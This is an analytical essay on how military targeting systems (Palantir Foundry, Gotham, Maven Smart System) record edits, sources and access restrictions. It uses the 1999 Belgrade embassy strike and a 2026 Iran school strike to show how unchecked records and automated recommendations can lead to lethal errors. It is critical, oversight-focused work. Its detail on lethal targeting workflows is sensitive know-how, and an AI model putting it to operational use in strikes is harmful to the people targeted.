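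Edited values may be hard to spot even for the people who build these systems. In the forum post *Deleting user created ontology objects*, Jenny had accidentally created objects while setting up an application and could not tell them from the ones in the source data. In another, *Check which instances of an object property have been edited via actions*, gmoore wanted to find a small number of mistaken edits and was planning to compare the whole column with the source. Forum posts come from people with problems, so they don't show how common this is.

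### Taking an edit back

If the analyst notices the mistake at once, they can click "Undo" in the message confirming the change. Palantir's *Revert or undo actions* warns that this message offers the only chance to undo the edit, and only to the person who made it. The undo also fails if anyone has since edited the object, even if they changed a different property. By June 1, nobody could undo the March edit this way.

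The analyst could instead type "fertilizer storage" into the record. The record would then match the register, but the value would still be an edit, so it would not update if the register's keepers changed the function again in August. Foundry has no direct way to discard one old edit and let the property take its value from the source again. A builder can discard every edit to the object type, but this would also erase good corrections to thousands of other buildings.

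A feature request on a forum describes a compute-intensive workaround for this. When the poster's team makes an edit it may want to reset, it stores the edit in a second object and feeds that object back through the data pipeline. Each build must put a new timestamp on every row, so Foundry has to reprocess the full object type.

### Letting the most recent value win

A builder can choose a different rule, under which an edit applies only if it is newer than the source row. Each source row then needs a timestamp in Coordinated Universal Time, not just a date. In Palantir's example, a ticket's source row has a timestamp of 9:00, so an edit to the ticket's title at 8:30 has no effect, but an edit to its priority at 9:30 applies. If a row has no timestamp, all its edits apply.

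This rule would have corrected the depot's record on June 1, because the register's entry was newer than the analyst's edit of March 10. But the timestamp applies to the whole row. If the register's keepers had changed only a telephone number that day, the rule would still have changed the building's function from the analyst's value to "general storage", even though nobody had reconsidered what the building was for.

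The result also depends on what the timestamp records. If the source has no timestamp, Palantir suggests that the builder adjust the timestamp column in the data pipeline. A builder might then stamp every row each night, even if nothing in it had changed. Suppose an analyst learns that a former barracks is now a clinic and corrects the record at 3 p.m. If the register still lists the building as a barracks and the pipeline stamps the row at 2 a.m., the record reverts to "barracks" overnight, whereas the default rule would have kept the correction.

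The latest entry is not always based on the latest evidence. If an analyst entered "ammunition storage" on June 5, that entry would override the June 1 inspection, even if the analyst relied on an interview about a visit two years earlier.

Switching to this rule later would not immediately correct the depot's record. Palantir treats existing edits as if users had made them at the moment of the switch. If the builder switched on July 1, the March edit would count as a July edit and override the register's June entry until the keepers next updated the row. A reviewer can't always work out the result from the screen either, because Foundry uses the timestamp in the source, and the screen shows a different date if a user has edited the timestamp property. A builder can also choose a different rule for each data source, so a building's name and function could follow different rules.

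The default seems better for protecting a correction, such as the clinic, and the alternative for removing an outdated claim, such as the depot's ammunition. For a property that might justify a strike, it would be safer to show both values. A builder could copy the register's function into a second property that no action can change, and display it beside the editable one. The reviewer would then see both "ammunition storage" and "fertilizer storage" and know to ask why they differ.

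### Properties with no source column

Some values have no source value that could conflict with them. Palantir's *Edit-only properties* describes properties that builders can add without a matching column in the source dataset. A builder might add an "analyst's assessment" property to every building, and users would fill it in through an action. Edits to such a property always apply, whichever rule the builder has chosen. Builders can also create a whole object type with no source dataset, so that every value comes from an action.

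The builder must still link an edit-only property to a dataset, whose permissions control who may see it. If "analyst's assessment" takes its permissions from the register's dataset, a reviewer who finds that link could mistake the register for the origin of the assessment. The builder can also map the property to a real source column later. Some buildings might then show values from the source and others old assessments, under the same label. The reviewer needs a record of the edit to find where an assessment came from.

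### What the change records capture

Foundry has three records that could help, and each has a different purpose.

| Record | What it covers | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Direct user edits to objects of one type | Edits from before someone switched it on, and changes that arrive from the source |
| Action log | Successful submissions of a particular action | Failed attempts, earlier submissions, and changes made without an action |
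| Audit logs | Activity on the platform, for security teams | A review screen for targeting staff, as far as Palantir's descriptions go |

Edit history is the most likely to reveal the change to the depot, but Palantir's *Enable user edit history* explains that someone has to switch it on for the object type. If a builder did so on April 1, the March 10 edit would not appear. The register's June 1 correction would not appear either, because it came through the pipeline. The reviewer would see an empty edit history even though the building's name and function had both changed.

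A builder also has to put the list on a screen. Palantir's *Edit History* documents the widget that displays it, which can show all of an object's properties or only the ones the builder selects. Palantir calls the list an "immutable audit trail", and end users can't alter or delete its entries, even after reversing an edit. But someone with authority to change the object type can switch off tracking, which permanently deletes the history for the whole object type. Foundry warns them and asks them to confirm before it does this.

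The action log is easier to use for drill-down because each entry is an object. Palantir's *Action log* explains that Foundry automatically links the entry to every object the action changed, so a reviewer could click from the depot to the edit. Each entry must include the user, the time, the action's version and the identifiers of the edited objects, but the values the user entered are optional. With only the required information, a reviewer would learn who ran "Change function" on the depot and when, but not what the function had been or what it became.

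A builder can fill some of these gaps. In an example from Palantir's *Parameters*, a hidden field passes a ticket's previous status to the action along with the new one, and a log could store both. Builders can also require an action log on every action that edits buildings, though this will not record earlier edits or direct changes to the source data.

The platform's audit logs are harder to tamper with. Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* describes them as append-only, meaning that new entries cannot replace old ones, and says that access to the archive is tightly restricted. Palantir's *Audit logs* explains how to send the logs to an organization's security monitoring system. A reviewer would probably have to ask an administrator to use the logs.

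These records matter most when someone later asks what the reviewer saw on the day of approval. Foundry can save source data combined with edits as a dataset, but Palantir's *Materializations* guarantees only the latest snapshot under the current storage system. To keep earlier snapshots, a builder has to set up a separate process before anyone needs them.

### Does anyone have to give a reason?

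As Palantir describes them, none of the three records requires the analyst to explain an edit or cite a report. The action log can store the context and motivation for a decision, but only if the builder includes them.

The simplest way to record the source of an edit is to add a comment box to the form. The form in Palantir's training exercise *Defining Action Parameters* asks for an object, a new priority and a comment. If the builder also sets the log to keep what the user enters, the comment stays with the edit. But the box, like an intel item's source field, would accept "updated" as well as a report's serial number.

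A builder could do better by having the analyst select the interview report as an object. The log can then save the report's properties, such as its title and serial number, but only if the field accepts a single report. The log also leaves out fields that refer to media files, so it would not record supporting images.

When one action changes ten buildings, Foundry creates one log entry for all ten. An analyst might read about a visit to the depot, then apply a change to a whole row of warehouses with the comment "seen by a visitor". A reviewer who opened any of the other nine buildings would find the same comment, with no sign that the visitor had entered only one.

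Foundry has a general tool for requiring justifications, called Checkpoints. Palantir's *Requesting justification for sensitive actions* tells administrators to check first that the tool covers the activity. Palantir's *Checkpoint types* lists activities such as exporting objects to Excel, uploading an attachment to an object and downloading a document, but not changing a property through an action. An organization could thus use Checkpoints to make an analyst justify downloading the depot's record. It would have to build a justification requirement into the action's form to cover changing the depot from a fertilizer warehouse to an ammunition store.

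### The coordinates of the Chinese embassy

The best-documented failure of an analyst-derived value predates Gotham, Foundry and Maven. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The strike killed three Chinese journalists, and China at first rejected the American explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). The CIA's director, George Tenet, described the error to a House committee that July in his testimony, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). He had reasons to present his own agency's failure carefully, but he was unusually specific about where the coordinates came from.

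The CIA had meant to target the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav military procurement agency. It had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the military needed coordinates. In mid-April, officers consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the headquarters or had the embassy in the right place.

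An intelligence officer then estimated the position with two land navigation techniques, intersection and resection. Soldiers use intersection to locate a distant point where lines drawn from known positions cross, and resection to work out their own position from landmarks. Tenet said the techniques give only an approximate location and that nobody should use them for aerial targeting. The officer's estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 meters from the headquarters.

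Coordinates look equally exact whether they come from a survey or an estimate, and the people who checked these did not learn that they were estimated. At the three CIA meetings where the target was reviewed, nobody explained or questioned how the location had been estimated. The estimate, in Tenet's words, "took on the mantle of fact". The target package contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate.

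The database checks could not have caught the mistake. In one check, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, NGA's predecessor, had entered in a database. Tenet called this circular. The comparison could have exposed a typing error, but not a mistake about which building stood at those coordinates. In another check, staff searched for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the target. They found nothing because the databases still had the Chinese embassy at its pre-1996 address, some four miles away. Satellite images showed no flags or other markings that would have identified the building as an embassy.

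American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address. But the report was mainly about something else, and nobody had copied the address into the database. Even a perfect link from the target to its sources would not have led reviewers to the report, because it was not one of those sources.

A record of the method would have given the reviewers a better chance of catching the error. Someone entering those coordinates by hand in Target Workbench today would face the same problem, since the location field has no place for the method. An edit history would have shown a reviewer with doubts who made the entry and when, but the reviewers had no doubts. A short note saying that the officer had estimated the position from a street address, using maps that did not show the building, might have raised some. Tenet concluded that target nominations in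 cities should include "the evidentiary basis for how that location was determined".

One intelligence officer outside the process had doubts. He had heard about the target by chance and remembered information placing the headquarters a block away. On May 4 he telephoned the task force in Naples to raise this. That evening he found more evidence that he was right, but he left for training before passing it on. When he returned on May 7 and learned that the strike was planned for that night, he called Naples again. The aircraft was already on its way, and the people he reached thought he meant that the building was some other legitimate target belonging to the directorate. A written objection attached to the coordinates on May 4 might have reached whoever approved the strike, if the record had a field for it and the approver checked it.

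## A source the reviewer is not permitted to open

A note explaining how an analyst located a building helps only the reviewers who have permission to read it. Intelligence agencies restrict reports to protect the people and methods behind them. Palantir's software can apply such restrictions to individual parts of an object, as its documentation and patents explain. The public evidence from a military system in use is press reporting on a US Army memo about one prototype.

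### Permissions and portion markings

In a paper report, a portion marking is the classification label on a single paragraph, so one page can mix secret and unclassified statements. Gotham applies the same idea to objects. According to Palantir's *Create object link*, a program can set the security of each property, media file or link separately. It must specify portion markings, permissions or both.

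*Techniques for replicating changes to access control lists on investigative analysis data* (Landau, Ducott and Garrod, 2014), a Palantir patent, describes how permissions and markings combine. A permission allows a group of users to do something, such as read a property. A marking can override that permission, because a user needs authorization for every marking on the property. If a property has two markings and a user in the permitted group is authorized for only one, that user gets no access to it.

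In the same design, a data source can have an access list separate from that of the value it supports. A reviewer might be allowed to see that the depot stores ammunition but not where that information came from. The software can also store the page or video frame that a value came from, so a reviewer with permission could go almost straight to the evidence.

Links can have different security from the objects they join. A reviewer with access to the depot and the interview report, but not to the link between them, could find each by searching and never learn that the report is the evidence for the depot.

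### One target, two reviewers

Anna and Ben, two hypothetical reviewers, are in the same targeting group and both have SECRET clearance. Anna can also see material marked PARTNER, which comes from an ally, and Ben can also see material marked HUMAN, which comes from human sources. Each opens the target for Harbor Road Depot and clicks through to the building.

| On the building | Markings | Anna | Ben |
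|---|---|---|---|
| Function: "ammunition storage" | SECRET | Sees it | Sees it |
| Satellite image of the loading bay | SECRET | Opens it | Opens it |
| Interview report: a visitor saw shells | SECRET, HUMAN | No access | Opens it |
| Inspection report: only fertilizer inside | SECRET, PARTNER | Opens it | No access |

Anna would probably reject the target, since her only evidence about the contents contradicts the stated function. Ben has a witness and no sign of disagreement, so he might well approve it. Both would be reasoning sensibly from what they can see. A higher clearance would not necessarily fix this, because neither reviewer's access includes all of the other's.

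The example puts the evidence on the building because none of the fields Palantir lists for an intel item holds a marking. Intel items may instead take the marking of their target. If so, an analyst who summarized the interview in an intel item would either reveal it to Anna or have to add HUMAN to the whole target, which would prevent her from reviewing the target at all.

### Does the screen show that something is missing?

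In Foundry, what a reviewer sees depends on which rule blocks them. Palantir's *Object and property security policies* explains that a user who fails the rule for an object doesn't see the object. A user who passes that rule but fails the rule for a property sees the object with that property empty. In Palantir's example, some users can see an airline passenger's flight number but not the passenger's name. They can guess that the software is hiding the name, because every passenger has one. But if a depot's "last inspected" field is empty, it could also mean that nobody has inspected the depot.

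Builders can choose to show a small label with the markings beside each value. Palantir's *Property security markings* does not say whether the label appears beside a value the user can't see. The label can also understate the restriction. A property marked unclassified inside a secret object is labeled unclassified, although users need secret clearance to see it.

Gotham's programming interface gives few clues about hidden reports either. When a program requests the objects linked to the depot, the reply contains the objects and a marker for the next page, according to Palantir's *List linked objects*, with no count of anything withheld. Gotham can also return an error stating that the user lacks permission to access information the request needs. That error would reveal that something exists, but Palantir does not specify whether a request for a hidden report produces it or an ordinary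 empty reply.

For images and video, Palantir's *Manage object security* warns that a file can have different permissions from the property that refers to it, so a user who can't see the reference may still be able to fetch the file. If a reviewer could see the reference but not fetch the file, the link wouldn't open, but they would know there was something to ask about.

Whether Anna can see calculated values, such as the depot's threat label, depends on the kind of restriction. According to Palantir's *Access control propagation*, markings carry over to data derived from a restricted dataset, while row-by-row filters do not. If a HUMAN marking protects the interview data, Anna may lose access to the threat label too. If a row filter protects it, she may see "High" without the interview data behind that rating.

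### The case for hiding a source completely

A leaked report from a human source can get that person killed. If only two outsiders entered the depot's storeroom that month, anyone who reads what the visitor saw has nearly identified the visitor. Other potential sources may then refuse to talk. A leaked intercept usually reduces future intelligence, because the people on the phone change how they communicate. The agency might then miss a call that would have shown the depot was harmless.

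The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 2 percent with 20 readers and about 63 percent with 1,000. A targeting platform with many users is therefore a poor place to keep an unrestricted copy.

Even a notice such as "one item withheld" can be harmful. In another Palantir patent, *Cross-ACL multi-master replication*, Ducott, Brainard and colleagues (2017) write that merely knowing top secret data exists may count as a security breach. A disloyal user could open the records of 500 buildings and list the ones with the notice. If the notice appeared on the depot's record the day after a phone call there, the user could guess that somebody was listening.

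Hiding the source can help reviewers too. An agency that had to reveal its source to every user might refuse to share the warning, and then Ben, like Anna, would not know that someone had seen shells.

These are good reasons to keep many reviewers away from a source, but they don't require anyone to approve a strike that nobody with access to the source has checked. An organization could have someone with access to all the evidence examine each target and record the result. It could also give every target a button for sending questions to the originating agencies, so that the button's presence wouldn't reveal whether anything was hidden. For the depot, the answer "the sighting is more than a year old" would probably protect the visitor and still warn the reviewer. There may be no time for this with a moving launcher.

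### When access changes after an approval

An agency may restrict a report after people have used it. In April, Anna reads the interview, which has only a SECRET marking, and approves the target. In May, the agency adds the HUMAN marking. If the object's history still showed the April version under its April marking, anyone with SECRET clearance could get around the new restriction by opening that version.

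Palantir's patent on managing object data describes an automatic check that an object's history does not reveal a component under outdated access rules. Landau and colleagues likewise apply a value's new access list to its earlier versions.

As a result, Anna can no longer show what she relied on. An investigator with HUMAN access could still find it, because the database in Landau and colleagues' design keeps old values so that analysts can establish "what was known when". It is harder to establish who could see those values at the time. When one database sends an access change to another, the receiving database may overwrite its old access lists as well as the current one. An investigator using that copy would find the HUMAN restriction on the April version and might wrongly conclude that Anna approved the target without seeing the interview.

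Restrictions can also apply to a target's progress. Palantir states in its Target Workbench brochure that users see only the stages of the targeting process they are authorized to see, so an imagery analyst would see only the columns relevant to imagery work. This makes sense because a leaked strike plan could endanger aircrew. But an analyst who noticed a mistake after sending the depot for approval might be unable to see that the strike was about to happen.

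### Sharing with allies

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Allies that share intelligence usually keep originator control, meaning that whoever issued a report decides who else may receive it. US agencies mark such reports ORCON. An allied reviewer could therefore receive the conclusion that a depot stores ammunition but not the American report behind it.

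The patent by Ducott and colleagues describes how databases with different access rules could share an object. It predates NATO's purchase and does not show how NATO set up its system. The patent's example, adapted here to the depot, has four databases.

1. Database A holds the depot's name, the interview and an intercepted call.
2. A sends B the name and the call, but not the interview.
3. A sends C the name and the interview, but not the call.
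4. B and C each send everything they have to D.

B's version lacks the interview. If D treated that as a deletion, it would delete the copy it got from C. Ducott and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate version history for each component instead of one for the whole object. B's update contains no newer version of the interview, so D keeps its copy.

A reviewer using D now sees both pieces of evidence, although A gave neither B nor C the full set. This is the intended result in the patent, where B and C may share freely with D. Under originator control, they would first need the consent of whoever issued each report. A reviewer using B is worse off, because B's database contains no trace of the interview and even B's administrators could not tell the reviewer that it exists.

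### Records that stay in an outside system

An agency can keep more control of its records by letting others search them without giving out copies. Gotham supports this through federated sources, which are outside systems it can query. In an example from Palantir's *Federated sources basics*, a program searches Wikipedia for "Palantir" and gets back an object for the article on *The Fellowship of the Ring*, with its title, web address and revision number. The program can list the object's properties and links as it would for one of Gotham's own objects, but it can't update the object.

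The object's identifier in this example includes the article's title but not its revision number, so opening the object again would probably fetch the current article, even if an analyst had relied on an older version. Palantir does not explain there what happens when an outside record changes or becomes unavailable, so the table shows what the design suggests would happen.

| What the outside system does | What the reviewer would probably find | How they could find out |
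|---|---|---|
| Changes the record | The new version | Compare its revision number with one the analyst wrote down |
| Removes the record | Nothing, or an error | Ask the system's owner |
| Withholds the record | Nothing, or an error | Ask the owner, who may not be allowed to answer |

One advantage of a federated report over a stored copy is that if the agency corrects the interview report, the reviewer gets the correction on the next request. But someone investigating the strike a year later needs the version the reviewer read. If the analyst saved a copy for that purpose, it would remain after the agency withdrew the original, which originator control is supposed to prevent.

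### The Army's memo on its command prototype

All these rules depend on working access controls. In September 2025, a US Army official concluded that the access controls in an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) did not work. NGC2 is a platform, separate from Maven, that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defense company Anduril leads the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and others as partners.

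BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the internal memo by Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". According to Chiulli, any authorized user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did. Some outside applications had not undergone Army security assessments, and one had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli's warning about insider threats and data spillage, which means data reaching people or systems that should not have it.

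In such a system, Anna could have opened the interview report despite lacking HUMAN access. That might have helped her review, but anyone who wanted to identify the visitor could have opened it too. Without logs, the Army could not have found out who had opened the report, or whether Ben had done so before approving the target.

Anduril replied that the report was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That could be true without answering Chiulli's complaint about access, because an organization can give users too much access even if the code has no flaws. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army prioritize and reduce vulnerabilities.

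Under Secretary Mike Obadal said the Army should raise such concerns in discussion, not by "writing a memo", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A discussion might well have been quicker, but it would have left outsiders with little to examine.

The Army has since expanded NGC2. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had chosen Anduril's Lattice software to bring together data, applications and AI models, with Palantir remaining a partner. The next month, the Army tested the system at Project Convergence, an exercise that includes allies, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) said that security teams continuously scan new software and that every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews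 before use. Those checks respond to Chiulli's concern about insecure software, but scanning code would not reveal whether an allied officer could open an American source report, or whether the system would record the access.

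## Maven Smart System in operation

On March 12, 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System (MSS) at AIPCon 9, a Palantir conference. In about two minutes, he went through the steps from detecting a vehicle to striking it. Palantir posted the recording, and both the company and Stanley's office had an interest in making the software look fast and simple. A sales demonstration is weak evidence of how units work in practice, but it shows which screens exist and roughly what they contain.

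### From a detection to a strike

Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a web page about the talk, has a transcript and captions for still frames from the video.

| Frame | What is on the screen | Source data in view |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Threat zones and range rings over Woody Island, in the South China Sea | Satellite image |
| Video | Vehicles inside red detection boxes | The video feed |
| Menu | A right-click on one vehicle, with the option "Nominate to board" | The video feed |
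| Target board | Cards in seven columns, from DELIBERATE and DYNAMIC to COMPLETE | None described |
| Asset recommender | A battlefield map and the available weapons | None described |
| Criteria | Sliders for weapon match, time to target, distance, fuel and munitions | None described |
| Top match | STRYKER1, an armored vehicle with a machine gun, 4 minutes 23 seconds from the target | None described |
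| Damage assessment | "Destroyed" and "no collateral damage", each above 95 percent | None described |

Business Insider's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026) reports that the map combined satellite imagery with several data feeds, including flight tracking, and that Stanley narrowed the possible targets to one car in a parking lot. He also pointed to combat footage of a strike.

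The person who right-clicks the vehicle is already looking at the sensor data, so they don't need to drill down. The next person sees a card on a board. In the captioned frames, nobody returns from the card to the video or opens an intelligence report, and Stanley mentions neither action in the transcript. Flecto describes only selected frames, so it could have missed a click between two of them. Even so, Stanley's spoken account goes straight from identifying the target to a course of action and then to the strike.

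In the top-match frame, the target's name is still "Computer Vision Detection". A reviewer could tell from this that a model had found the target, but not which model or in which video. The middle columns are PENDING PAIRING, PAIRED, IN EXECUTION and PENDING BDA, for matching a weapon to the target, using it and assessing the damage. No column name refers to vetting or validation, as with Target Workbench's default columns, though staff may do both under DELIBERATE, the usual term for targets planned in advance.

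The estimate of 4 minutes 23 seconds suggests that checking need not delay a strike. While the armored vehicle gets into position, someone could replay the video to look at the car again, provided that the card links to the video and someone is assigned to check it.

Stanley argued mainly that MSS replaces eight or nine separate systems, between which people used to move detections by hand. He said the process once took hours and now takes significantly less, but he gave no new figure. Using one system could also help a reviewer, since a person copying a detection between systems can easily leave out the image identifier, though Stanley mentioned only the time saved.

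### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army command that deploys at short notice, developed much of MSS through its own exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening in 2020, during an early exercise, when a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers checked the suggestion against the same images on their own computers. Once they had decided that the program was right, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

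The best-known result comes from the later Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher, interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023.

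The hundredfold reduction in staff is hard to interpret because Probasco does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. Elsewhere, the study measures progress by the efficiency of targeting. The two head counts may also cover different work. The 20 people in the cell relied on software from at least 21 companies, some of which had engineers working beside the soldiers, while the 2003 figure may include people who gathered and prepared the intelligence. The corps was also firing at practice targets, and a cell can become very fast at hitting old tanks without anyone learning how often it would mistake a clinic for a barracks.

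Probasco says little about how people checked individual targets. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review, then passes a strike request through the chain of command. Soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off for this reason. This is evidence of human judgment, because they could only have noticed by comparing the output with what they saw for themselves. It doesn't show how many of the targets they approved were checked this way, or whether anyone opened a report as well as an image.

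Army leaders hoped to go much further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, where a decision could be either choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Seconds per target

Public figures for Maven's speed measure different things, and the older ones are now history. The last column converts each into an average interval.

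| Figure | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Army's hope of 1,000 decisions an hour | 2024 | 3.6 seconds |
| Fewer than 100 targets a day | Before Maven sped up the work | More than 14 minutes |
| About 5,000 targets a day | Reported in 2026 | 17 seconds |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | First day of the Iran war, 2026 | Under 86 seconds |
| 13,000 targets struck in a month | First month of the Iran war, 2026 | 3 minutes 19 seconds |

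The rates of 100 and 5,000 come from a weak source, AI Directory's summary of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The fiftyfold increase between them is consistent with a better source, CSIS, which cites the same book for an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster.

These intervals do not measure how long a reviewer spent on each target. If 100 people had shared the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, each would have had ten, or more than an hour per target in a 12-hour shift. The count is also based on when the weapons struck, and people could have examined the evidence for a fixed target months earlier. The military approved a target every 86 seconds only if all the reviewing took place that day.

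Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in Iran, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

At 12 hours a day for 14 days, that person had about five minutes per target. The planners in 2003, working 40 hours a week, had between 52 and 104 hours per target. The gap is so large that the two jobs were probably different. The person in 2026 may have been arranging strikes on targets that other people had already researched. If those five minutes included the only check of the evidence, the person had time to look at an image but not to read several reports. Sankar, who was promoting the software, didn't say which was the case.

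### How often the models are right

The most widely quoted accuracy figures are also from 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data that Air Force Times repeats. In that data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

Out of 100 objects, Maven would therefore have got about 40 wrong and an analyst about 16. The figures do not separate objects that the model missed from objects that it mislabelled. A reviewer can open the image and dispute a wrong label, but a missed object never appears as a card. If reviewers do no better than the analysts did, about one object in six will still be misidentified after they open the image.

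These tests are now more than two years old, so 60 percent is not a reliable figure for Maven's accuracy today. CSIS writes that the system's performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment but provides no newer accuracy rate. The 60 percent also measures only how well the system recognizes objects in images, not whether a database correctly lists a known building as the enemy's.

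### Targets and language models in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. CSIS says that US forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Later counts vary. On the war's 32nd day, Democracy Now! reported the Trump administration's figure of 11,000, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the total at 13,000 after one month. O'Connor was writing about a joint campaign, so the larger number may include Israeli strikes.

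Targets struck with Maven's help were not necessarily chosen by a model. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which Palantir had built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The second claim is much stronger, and it may count every target struck as one that Claude proposed.

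According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Neither task requires the model to check whether a building's record is correct. If a warehouse is wrongly recorded as an ammunition store, the model can still write a legal case that would be sound for an ammunition store.

This account rests largely on anonymous sources. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, none of whom agreed to be named, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried one of the Post's stories. Business Insider said in March that it had not independently confirmed that Maven was used in the war or that Claude was part of the software.

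Investigators may also find it hard to reconstruct what Claude did. After a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the model, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. If the Pentagon complies, investigators could not simply rerun the model on the same records to see whether it ranked a target the same way. They would need the outputs the military saved at the time.

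### The record behind the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In October 2026 the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Its findings are known only through people who described them to reporters.

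The error was traced to an outdated record. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labeled the school as a military target when it reached US Central Command, which ran the war. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound but was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016.

According to the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's authoritative register of targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the register.

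A reviewer who drilled down from the target to the register would therefore have found the same wrong label. The analyst's note, like the 1997 report with the Chinese embassy's correct address, was not among the target's sources, so finding it would have required a separate search for everything known about the place.

The imagery might have helped reviewers more. The New York Times reported that it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the new fence. If so, a reviewer who opened the image could have seen that a wall separated the building from the base. Military compounds have internal walls too, so the wall alone would not have shown that the building was a school. But satellite images also showed public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on asphalt. It is not publicly known which of these were visible in the image the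 reviewers had, or whether any reviewer opened it.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The story does not identify the platform as MSS. Such alerts are useful because they reach reviewers who had not planned to look at the source, but they only help if someone then checks it.

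*AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Hindustan Times' summary of a Bloomberg report on the inquiry, gives a seemingly conflicting account. Officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI and expected MSS to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The accounts could both be true if the alerts were in a different system, or if some staff saw them while others assumed the evidence was sound because MSS had not flagged it.

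Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Such a tool might have compared the label with the image. It could have found the analyst's note only if it was also connected to the system that held the note.

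### Two accounts of human review

Palantir and the Pentagon both say that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information quickly while humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir's head of UK and European operations told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision and added, "That's the current setup", according to Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*.

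These statements concern who decides, but Palantir leaves it to the customer how much that person examines first. Polly Scully, who leads the company's UK defense work, told Rozouvan that the system can adapt to however much a military wants to automate, within legal bounds. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. In another example from a Palantir representative, the software sent a target to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Both cases involve a human, but a pilot about to fire cannot stop to read an interview report.

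CSIS is more positive, saying that MSS lets analysts validate AI labels quickly and easily and can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. That is plausible for labeling a truck in a video, where the evidence and the label are on the same screen. But CSIS gives evidence only of speed and doesn't report how many wrong labels the analysts caught.

Albergotti (2026) offers the strongest defense of the software in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials told him that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. On this account, people would have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have requested a computer vision comparison of old and new satellite images.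 Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested one. An internet search would have found the school, so more automation might have prevented the strike.

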